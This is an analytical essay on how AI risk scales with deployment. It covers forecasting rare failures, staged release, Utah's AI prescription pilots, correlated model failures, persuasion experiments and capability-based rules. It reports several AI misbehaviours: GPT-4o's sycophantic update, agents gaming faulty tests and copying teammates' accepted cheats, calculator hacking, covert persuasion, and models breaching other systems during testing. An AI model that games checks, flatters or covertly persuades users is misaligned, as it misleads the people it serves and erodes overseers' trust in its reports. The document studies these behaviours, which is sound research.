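The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe enough to release. The straight-line method suits safety decisions because it leans towards overestimating, but a developer who relied on it would still get a forecast that was too low about a third of the time.

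A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers repeatedly asked Claude 3.5 Haiku thousands of questions and checked whether the answers contained useful instructions. In some cases, no test query produced useful instructions more than half the time, but at least one query in the larger set did. The method predicted 75% of these cases.

The test and deployment queries in these experiments came from the same source, so the kind of query did not change. In real use, people find new uses for a model, and those who want to misuse it change their approach when one fails. The deployment sets were also at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that scale, but they could not check because generating billions of queries would cost too much.

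Even so, their forecasting method suits regulation better than a pass mark, because the forecast depends on the expected number of queries. A pass mark is the same whether a thousand people or a billion will use the model. A regulator could ask a provider for a forecast at its planned scale of use, and for a new one before use grows tenfold.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Several papers have since built on this approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst case among untested queries. It reports reliable forecasts on 7,725 rephrased harmful requests, but 30% of them served as the test set, so the forecast covered only a little over twice as many queries as the test. This result provides almost no evidence about how well the method would forecast for a billion queries.

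*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more precise way to measure very small elicitation probabilities, which could give the straight line better data points. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to change the AI system rather than the forecast, by training agents whose behaviour on a small set of tasks predicts their worst behaviour on a large one. If this works, a regulator might prefer a slightly less capable system whose failures are predictable.

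The follow-up closest to real use came from OpenAI. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted the failures. Because the questions came from real users, the replayed conversations contained few signs of a test, and the model labelled them as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

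OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results after release. Across the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, simulating deployment predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests.

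For GPT-5.4, the method was only about as accurate overall as assuming that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Its largest error was an underestimate, which is the more dangerous kind. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, and the actual figure was 35.2.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent ten messages each, a failure just below that rate could happen nearly 60,000 times a week. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general problem, because severe behaviours concentrate where evaluation is weakest. OpenAI still relies on deliberate attacks and targeted tests to find the rarest failures.

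### Evidence from users

OpenAI could run this test because it had an archive of conversations from its many users, which a start-up would lack. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That level of accuracy would still be useful to a small developer or an outside auditor. But the best evidence about how models behave stays with the companies that run them, which, as OpenAI acknowledges, usually cannot share private conversations with outside researchers.

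The operator of a small service may also be slow to notice its faults. At 1,000 queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once every three years, and the operator may well dismiss it as a fluke. At a billion queries a day, it happens often enough for someone to see a pattern and test a fix. If a thousand small services run the same model, they will have about one such failure a day between them, but nobody will connect the cases unless the operators report them to the same place. This is a good reason to make even small operators report serious incidents, since filing a report takes little effort.

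### Iterative deployment and its critics

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a policy of *iterative deployment*, in which the company releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI used to expect AI to leap from toy problems to world-changing power, which would have left little chance to practise. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so mistakes with current systems can help it anticipate problems with later ones. Gradual releases also give the rest of society time to adapt.

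Experience supports part of this. After about two years of letting outside developers use its models, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that could work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, and OpenAI then restored limited access.

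That case shows the value of real use, but the users were OpenAI's own staff. It is therefore better evidence for *staged release* than for giving a model to everyone at once. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, and each step depends on what the previous one showed.

Expanding use in stages can limit how many failures occur before a company is able to stop and fix the cause. By the rule of three, if a company sees no failures in n uses, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. A next stage ten times as large should therefore bring at most about 30 failures. If the company instead goes straight from 1,000 failure-free tests to a billion uses, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about three million. Staging helps only if someone notices the failures before the next stage begins.

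Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting its history. The post attributes OpenAI's initial decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, to its old belief in sudden leaps. Brundage replied that the caution was justified at the time and fully consistent with iterative deployment. OpenAI did release GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller version.

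The dispute affects what a company should do when it has little evidence either way. If caution is part of iterative deployment, the company keeps a release small until the evidence supports a larger one, whereas if caution is outdated, it expands until something goes wrong. Brundage seems to have the better argument, since a short period without accidents provides very little evidence about rare ones.

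Other objections apply even to a careful staged release. The people who suffer the first failures have usually not agreed to take part in an experiment, and a later improvement does not undo their injury. A company may also learn little from harm it can't see, such as a user's hospital admission weeks after a conversation. Some failures are too severe to allow for the sake of learning from them. OpenAI accepts that risks may one day outweigh benefits and suggests it might then limit a model to trusted users. A government may also impose such a limit, as has happened with some of Anthropic's models.

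A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) people have already downloaded. Staged release is therefore a much weaker safeguard for downloadable models after the final stage.

### Utah's acne pilot

A medical pilot in Utah puts staged release into an agreement with a regulator. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, announced that Utah had authorised its AI to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, which the company called a first in the United States. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The AI then draws up a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the three stages:

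| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | After that | A 10% sample each month, plus every side effect or referral to a physician | None given |

To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that pilots move out of close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". The office can end an agreement at any time.

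If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.6%, so a service that went on to treat 50,000 people could still cause up to 300 such events. The agreement target is also imprecise because it relies on a small sample. If the AI agrees with physicians in 95 of the first 100 cases, the long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. A pilot that can reach its third stage in three months would also miss side effects that take a year to appear.

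The small numbers are tolerable mostly because of what is already known from outside the pilot. The AI can prescribe only pre-approved acne medicines that patients apply to the skin, and doctors have used such treatments for decades, so the pilot doesn't need to test whether they are safe. It does need to test whether the AI chooses sensibly among them and recognises patients who need a doctor, and 500 cases should be enough to reveal frequent mistakes. The state's office follows the same reasoning when it decides what to allow, and is less willing to test products whose mistakes would be more serious or harder to undo.

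An earlier Utah pilot shows how easily a patient count can mislead. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the first plan, under which physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, an article by the health-law firm Hooper Lundy. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended each agreement as "a controlled test" of safety and governance. Hooper Lundy also notes that the reported incidents had posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients.

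To move to the second phase, Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total. The state later changed the rule to require 250 in each group of medications before that group can advance. This is an improvement because 250 prescriptions spread evenly over ten groups would give each group only 25, and a group with no failures in 25 prescriptions could still have a failure rate of up to about 12%. With 250 in each group, the limit falls to 1.2%.

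### When oversight should loosen and when it should tighten

Utah's pilot removes one duty after 100 patients and another after 500, whereas a threshold based on user numbers adds duties as a service grows because a fault could hurt more people. Utah's patient count reflects how much evidence physicians have gathered, but only because they checked every one of those cases. A chatbot could gain a hundred million users without anyone checking its answers, and that growth would not justify relaxing the rules.

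Loosening rules as use grows makes sense when failures show up quickly, do little lasting damage and happen often enough to appear in a small group, and when later users resemble the earlier ones. Acne treatment seems to meet these conditions fairly well. An AI that advised suicidal patients would not, because a single failure could be fatal and 500 uneventful cases would be weak evidence of safety. For harms that severe, and for failures too rare to appear in any pilot, duties should grow with the number of users, especially where the cost of a safeguard is mostly fixed.

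A regulator can also relax the checks on individual cases while increasing scrutiny of the system as a whole. Under Utah's 10% rule, physicians would review 100 prescriptions a month if the service handled 1,000, and 10,000 if it handled 100,000. If the AI makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, the smaller sample has about a 10% chance of including a case, while the larger one would include about ten. Each patient would have less individual protection than in the first stage, even though physicians would review far more prescriptions overall. Once the service was large enough, the regulator could lower the percentage and ask the company to spend the savings on looking for rarer harms.

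Evidence from use also goes out of date when the product changes. Calculator hacking appeared in a new version of ChatGPT, after older versions had handled a very large number of conversations. If Nolla replaced its model after 500 patients, the results from those patients would be weaker evidence about the new one. Physicians should then go back to checking every prescription until the new model has its own record.

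## Failures that reach many people at once

When a company changes a model, the change reaches everyone who uses it, often within days. A million people who rely on one model share its bad updates and blind spots, and they would share fewer if they were spread over many models. The expected number of failures can be the same in both cases, but failures are more likely to affect many people at once when everyone uses the same model. The expected-harm formula leaves out this difference.

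Suppose N people each use a model once a day, and each use has a probability p of failing. The average number of failures a day is N × p. The variance, which measures how far individual days stray from that average, is

*variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]*

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the model's failures for any two users. It is 0 if the model failing one user doesn't change the chance that it fails another, and 1 if the model fails either everyone or no one on any given day. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is measured in failures.

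The formula adds the variance of each user's result to the covariance between users' results. Each result has a variance of p(1 − p), so N users contribute Np(1 − p). Each user also forms a pair with each of the N − 1 others, and each of these N(N − 1) pairings adds ρp(1 − p), because a shared cause pushes both results the same way. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (Kadane, 2014) gives essentially this derivation. A million users form about a trillion pairings, so even a tiny correlation can add more to the total than all the individual variances combined.

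A model with a million users and a daily failure rate of one in 1,000 users produces an average of 1,000 failures a day. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, and nearly every day brings between 900 and 1,100 failures. If the correlation between users' failures, ρ, is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160. At this failure rate, even this small correlation means that once the model has failed one user, any other user's chance of a failure that day is 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

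| Users | Average failures a day | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 32 | 3,160 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 3.16 million |

The average per user is the same in every row. Independent failures become more predictable as a service grows, because the standard deviation falls from 100% of the average to 0.1%. With the correlation, the standard deviation stays above 300% of the average however large the service gets. Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment, and they call the part of the formula in square brackets the *design effect*. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* uses the same correlation of 0.01, which multiplies the standard error by 1.04 with ten patients per group and by 3.31 with 1,000.

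A standard deviation of 3,160 doesn't determine how often bad days occur or how bad they are. One service with these figures might have no failures on ten days out of eleven and 11,000 on the other. Another might have about 1,000 on almost every day, but fail all million users once in 100,000 days, or about once in 270 years. Both have the same average and the same ρ. The second pattern follows from a model of soybean seedlings that Kadane discusses. A few weeks of use would reveal the first pattern, but the second would probably stay hidden until the day every user was affected.

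When many failures happen on the same day, the average harm from each can also rise, because hospitals and crisis lines that cope with 1,000 extra cases a day may not cope with 11,000. However, a problem that produces 11,000 complaints in one day is hard to overlook.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash,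 explains what went wrong* reports 500 million active users at the time.

OpenAI thinks the fault came from several changes that had each looked good separately but caused it together. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and the results of its standard tests were good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

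A small trial can't catch a shared fault if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's trial measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery, as the ratings from Claude's users also suggest. A slower rollout would have helped more. If OpenAI had limited the release to a tenth of its users that weekend and still noticed the problem by Sunday, at most 50 million people would have had the faulty version.

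Nobody knows how many people the update harmed. OpenAI gives no count, and many of the 500 million will not have used ChatGPT in those few days.

Central control spread the fault, but it also let the company restore the old behaviour for all its users in about a day. If a hundred companies had made this mistake separately, each would have had to notice it and ship its own fix, and the smallest might have taken months because so few users would have complained. A fault that causes 10,000 failures a day for five days does less total damage than one that causes 1,000 a day for 100 days. Having one provider is therefore an advantage only when the fault is easily noticed and the provider can reverse it, which it cannot do for copies that people have downloaded and run themselves.

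### Whether more models would help

Spreading users over several models should make very bad days rarer. If ten equally reliable models had 100,000 users each and failed independently, the standard deviation in the example would drop from 3,160 to 1,000. With a thousand models it would drop to about 105. The average would stay at 1,000 failures a day.

But different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same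 wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although no public information links the two models.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. If that trend holds, the models on the market could become less diverse as they improve, however many companies make them.

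More recent results also suggest that different models tend to fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that if two models have different providers or architectures, that is weak evidence that they will fail independently.

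Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, compared copies of one model with different models on true-or-false-style questions about common misconceptions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. The researchers calculate the effective number of independent forecasters as N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ], where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies to hardly more. Part of the cause seems to be the training step that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. The cross-model comparison used only small open models, so the exact figures may not apply to leading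 models.

These correlations are for answers to the same question. Users mostly ask different questions, so the correlation between their failures on an ordinary day is surely much lower. Suppose it is 0.01 for two users of the same model, and that moving them to different models reduces it in the same proportion as in Begin and colleagues' tests, to about 0.006. Ten models would then reduce the standard deviation only to about 2,500, and adding more could not reduce it below about 2,400.

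Jo (2026) objects in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that estimates of excess agreement can almost vanish when researchers choose a different baseline for independence. This is a fair criticism of the 33% figure, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two unrelated people would also pick the same one more than a third of the time. The choice of baseline matters less for the people affected, who are harmed whether their models failed together because of similar training or because the question was hard. It matters a good deal for policy, because if hard questions cause most of the agreement, adding companies to the market will do little to reduce it.

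### Harm without a bad day

A shared model can also lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual has gone wrong. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this for a simple hiring market. *Algorithmic monoculture* is their term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a shared algorithm, which gives both firms the same list if both use it. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it.

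If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the runner-up on a list that may have misjudged the candidates, whereas its own evaluator would give it an independent assessment. A sufficiently accurate algorithm makes up for losing that assessment. When the algorithm is only just accurate enough to do so, a firm gains almost nothing by using it but harms its rival, because a more accurate firm that hires first leaves a weaker pool behind. Each firm ignores the harm to the other, so both adopt the algorithm and both end up worse off.

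The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate ranked first on either list must still be better on average than the one ranked second on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must be better off when the firm that hired first ranked candidates less accurately. Both conditions are plausible, and neither involves a crisis or a faulty algorithm.

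The theorem shows that such a loss can occur, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The result also depends on competition for the same candidates, and people who ask a chatbot for recipes don't compete in this way.

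Kim and colleagues tested the idea in simulations based on 20 language models' scores for real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would pick the same quarter. Some of those excluded may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every exclusion was necessarily unfair.

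A fuller simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, gave results more favorable to shared models. Applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all firms used a single model, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose. Firms did worst when they all used a single randomly chosen model and best when each used the latest model from a different company, even though those models were more alike than a random mix. A rule that promoted variety for its own sake could therefore do more harm by reducing accuracy than good by making firms' decisions more independent.

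Shared errors also weaken the common safety measure of having one AI model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Copies of a model can also influence one another when they work together as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

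Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These two groups may have differed in other ways, since a problem that invites cheating produces both more cheats to see and more agents inclined to copy them. Vaid avoided this difficulty in a later experiment by planting the cheats. A single planted cheat marked as accepted raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% in a second and from 17% to 58% in a third. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

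Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. With one cheater in the record and no label on its code, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. Once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, most agents cheated despite a warning.

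Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating reached 30% within a few rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, though, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

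Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of them used one kind of programming task, so they can't show how often this happens in real companies. But they show that a model's chance of failure per use isn't always fixed. A developer who tested one agent at a time would have measured 7% and missed what the same agent did in a team. Counting users wouldn't reveal it either, because a single customer can run all 256 agents.

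### Small biases, repeated

Users complained about the GPT-4o update within days. Röttger and colleagues set out their own threat model, not the European Commission's, in which biases are too slight for anyone to complain about but their effects add up over millions of conversations.

Röttger and colleagues' examples include a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, one that reinforces gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, and one that treats American customs as the norm everywhere. A model could also mislead people about climate change. None of this requires an advanced model or bad intent from the user. Röttger and colleagues don't expect these harms to be catastrophic, but they don't estimate how much any opinion has changed.

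The argument depends on the errors pointing in the same direction. Suppose talking to a chatbot moves each of a million users by one point on a 100-point scale of support for some policy. If the direction is random for each person, the movements almost cancel, and average opinion typically moves by about a thousandth of a point. If the model always leans the same way, average opinion moves by a full point. If users were spread across models with different leanings, the shift in average opinion would fall somewhere in between.

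### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a deliberate version of this threat. They built a chatbot with standard features such as web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it. After four weeks, they randomly divided the participants into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

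| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words about the policy per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Even among people who did receive a covert argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.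 A passing remark in a chat about household budgets evidently persuades much less than a sustained argument.

Timing also accounts for some of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though Velez and colleagues warn against reading this comparison as causal. They did not measure how long the open conversation's 21-point effect lasted.

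A one-point shift could still decide a close vote. Among 100 million voters, a million people would change sides, enough to turn a defeat by 49.5% to 50.5% into a win by the same margin. That calculation assumes that every voter uses the chatbot and that the one-point figure applies to a campaign with a single aim. In the experiment, the chatbot pushed supporters one way and opponents the other, but a company that wanted the policy to pass could gain votes only from people who didn't already support it. If half the voters used the chatbot, half of those users already supported the policy, and one in 100 of the other users changed their minds, the policy would gain 250,000 votes.

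The confidence interval is also too wide to be conclusive, since it includes both no effect and a shift of 3.7 points, which would decide many elections. Narrowing the margin of error to about half a point either way would take roughly 76,000 participants, compared with the 2,566 who completed the final survey.

By the same figures, openly persuading one user in 21 would move average opinion as much as covertly influencing all of them. The greater danger may therefore be slanted answers to people who ask a chatbot directly about politics. Such conversations are uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, in which 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The count of monthly users that Röttger and colleagues propose would show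 how many people a biased model could influence, but not how many had ever raised politics with it.

The experiment leaves much of the threat model untested. It covered one policy, which the researchers chose because few people hold firm views on it, and they expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasion. A bias that persists for years could have a larger effect than one that lasts eight weeks, although the weekly surveys gave no sign that the effect was growing. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, which can make it more effective. The experiment also did not examine stereotypes in stories or American customs presented as normal, which can appear in conversations unrelated to politics.

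Covert persuasion leaves evidence because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it, though they used it about as much as other participants. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could look for changes in a chatbot's answers to the same questions. Auditors would have fewer products to check in a market with one dominant model than in a market of a hundred. But the chatbot in this experiment chose its side according to each user's opinion, so an auditor who sent it neutral questions from a new account could easily have missed the pattern. Auditors would have to pose as users with different views and compare the answers.

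## Dangers that need few users, and rules based on capability

Flattery and slanted answers do more damage the more people use a chatbot, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one account. If an AI model enabled that person to make a pathogen that killed 100,000 people, it would hardly matter whether the model had a thousand other users or a billion.

Models that can break into computers raise the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic shared an earlier Mythos model only with selected companies. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) implies that about 50 organisations had it in April 2026. Anthropic was already investigating a report that a small group in a private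 online forum had gained access without permission. That model would have fallen below any plausible user threshold at the time.

### Why more users still matter

Reach does affect how likely it is that somebody will misuse a dangerous model. Let q be the share of people with access who both would and could misuse it in a given year. One randomly chosen user does not misuse it with probability 1 − q, and none of M users does with probability (1 − q)^M. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore

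*1 − (1 − q)^M*

Nobody knows the true value of q for any model. If it were one in ten million, the results would be:

| People with access (M) | Chance of at least one misuse | Expected number of people who misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 63% | 1 |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1 billion | Practically 100% | 100 |

Limiting a model to 10,000 users instead of 100 million turns a catastrophic attack from a near certainty into a remote possibility. Cutting a service from a billion users to 500 million would do almost nothing to prevent one, because the chance of at least one attack would still be practically 100%. It would help against smaller crimes such as online extortion, where the number of attackers matters more than whether there is one.

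By the same formula, a larger service needs much better safeguards to keep the chance of misuse at 1%. With 10,000 users, q can be as high as one in a million, but with 100 million users it has to be one in ten billion, which is less than one person in the world's population. So even if a model is regulated because of a dangerous ability, the strength of its safeguards should depend partly on the number of users.

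This doesn't justify a rule based only on user numbers. If duties began at ten million users, a service with nine million would be exempt, even though its chance of misuse would already be 59%.

### What the formula assumes

The calculation wrongly assumes that all users are alike. A developer that vets its first 10,000 users can lower q, but criminals and foreign intelligence services have more reason than most people to seek access. If one attacker with a 50% chance of success gets in, the chance of misuse is at least 50%, however small the group. M also has to include people using stolen passwords or stolen copies of the model, so it may be larger than the number of official customers.

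Users also don't act independently. Many can misuse a well-protected model only after someone discovers a *jailbreak*, a technique that bypasses its safeguards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone finds a powerful jailbreak and shares it, after which one user in a million would misuse the model, and that nobody can misuse it otherwise. The average q is still one in ten million. But with 100 million users, the chance of any misuse is 10%, instead of the 99.995% it would be if users acted independently, and if misuse happens, about 100 people will be responsible. Wider reach probably raises the 10% as well, since more people would be looking for jailbreaks.

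Finally, the formula gives the chance that someone misuses this particular model, which may be much larger than the danger the model adds. If attackers could do just as well with another model, cutting off access to this one would only make them switch.

### Accidents inside the developer

A model can also cause harm without having any customers, including harm to companies that do not use it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Meta had become the third major AI developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

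The misuse formula covers an employee who turns a model against others. With 5,000 staff and the same q, the chance of this is 0.05%. The formula leaves out accidents, which can happen when nobody wants to do harm, because it gives zero whenever q is zero, whatever the model does.

The risk of accidents depends on how many tasks the model carries out and how much freedom it has. If each of R tasks has an independent chance a of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − a)^R. With 50,000 tasks and a one in 100,000 chance per task, this is about 39%. A single engineer could start all 50,000 tasks. The tasks also share a model and often a test environment, so one badly configured network connection could cause many accidents at once.

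A developer can reduce this risk by cutting test machines off from the internet, monitoring what the model does and stopping a test that goes wrong. Those precautions have to be in place before release, so a duty that applies only once a developer has a million customers would come too late to require them.

### How a capability-based rule works

A capability-based rule names a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. If tests show that a model has this ability, the rule requires safeguards or limits on access.

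In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that a company could define such a threshold by a model's capabilities or directly by risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold is closer to what matters, but estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Capabilities are easier to test, so they are often used as an imperfect proxy for risk.

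Raman and colleagues recommend comparing the model with a suitable base case. A model that guides a novice through work only a specialist could do before adds much more to a would-be attacker's abilities than one that repeats a textbook's account of a virus, which the attacker could already read. They also want thresholds to include a margin of safety, so that safeguards begin well before the estimated point of danger.

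The EU's Code of Practice, which AI companies can follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, names the dangers to look for. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, lists four from its third draft, and the final version of July 2025 kept them:

- help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
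- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale
- loss of control over models that act autonomously

The draft called for tests including practical tasks, simulations, red-teaming and *human uplift studies*, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. A previous draft, as Raman and colleagues quote it, asked providers to state when they would stop developing or deploying a model because its safeguards were not good enough. This is the part of a capability-based rule most likely to cost a company money, so it matters who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

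### Testing ability and behaviour together

Vanschoren wrote his study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which also published Röttger and colleagues' proposal to count users. He argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk. A very capable model may refuse to help with an attack, while a weaker one may help as much as it can. He therefore proposes two triggers for classifying a model as a systemic risk: *capability benchmarks*, which measure what it can do, and *safety benchmarks*, which measure how readily it produces harmful output.

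Testing would have two tiers to limit the cost. Every general-purpose model would undergo a fairly cheap set of capability tests, plus some quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a minimum would move on to detailed safety tests, as would any model meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever its score. A group of experts would set the minimum, and Vanschoren suggests the authorities might update the tests every six months.

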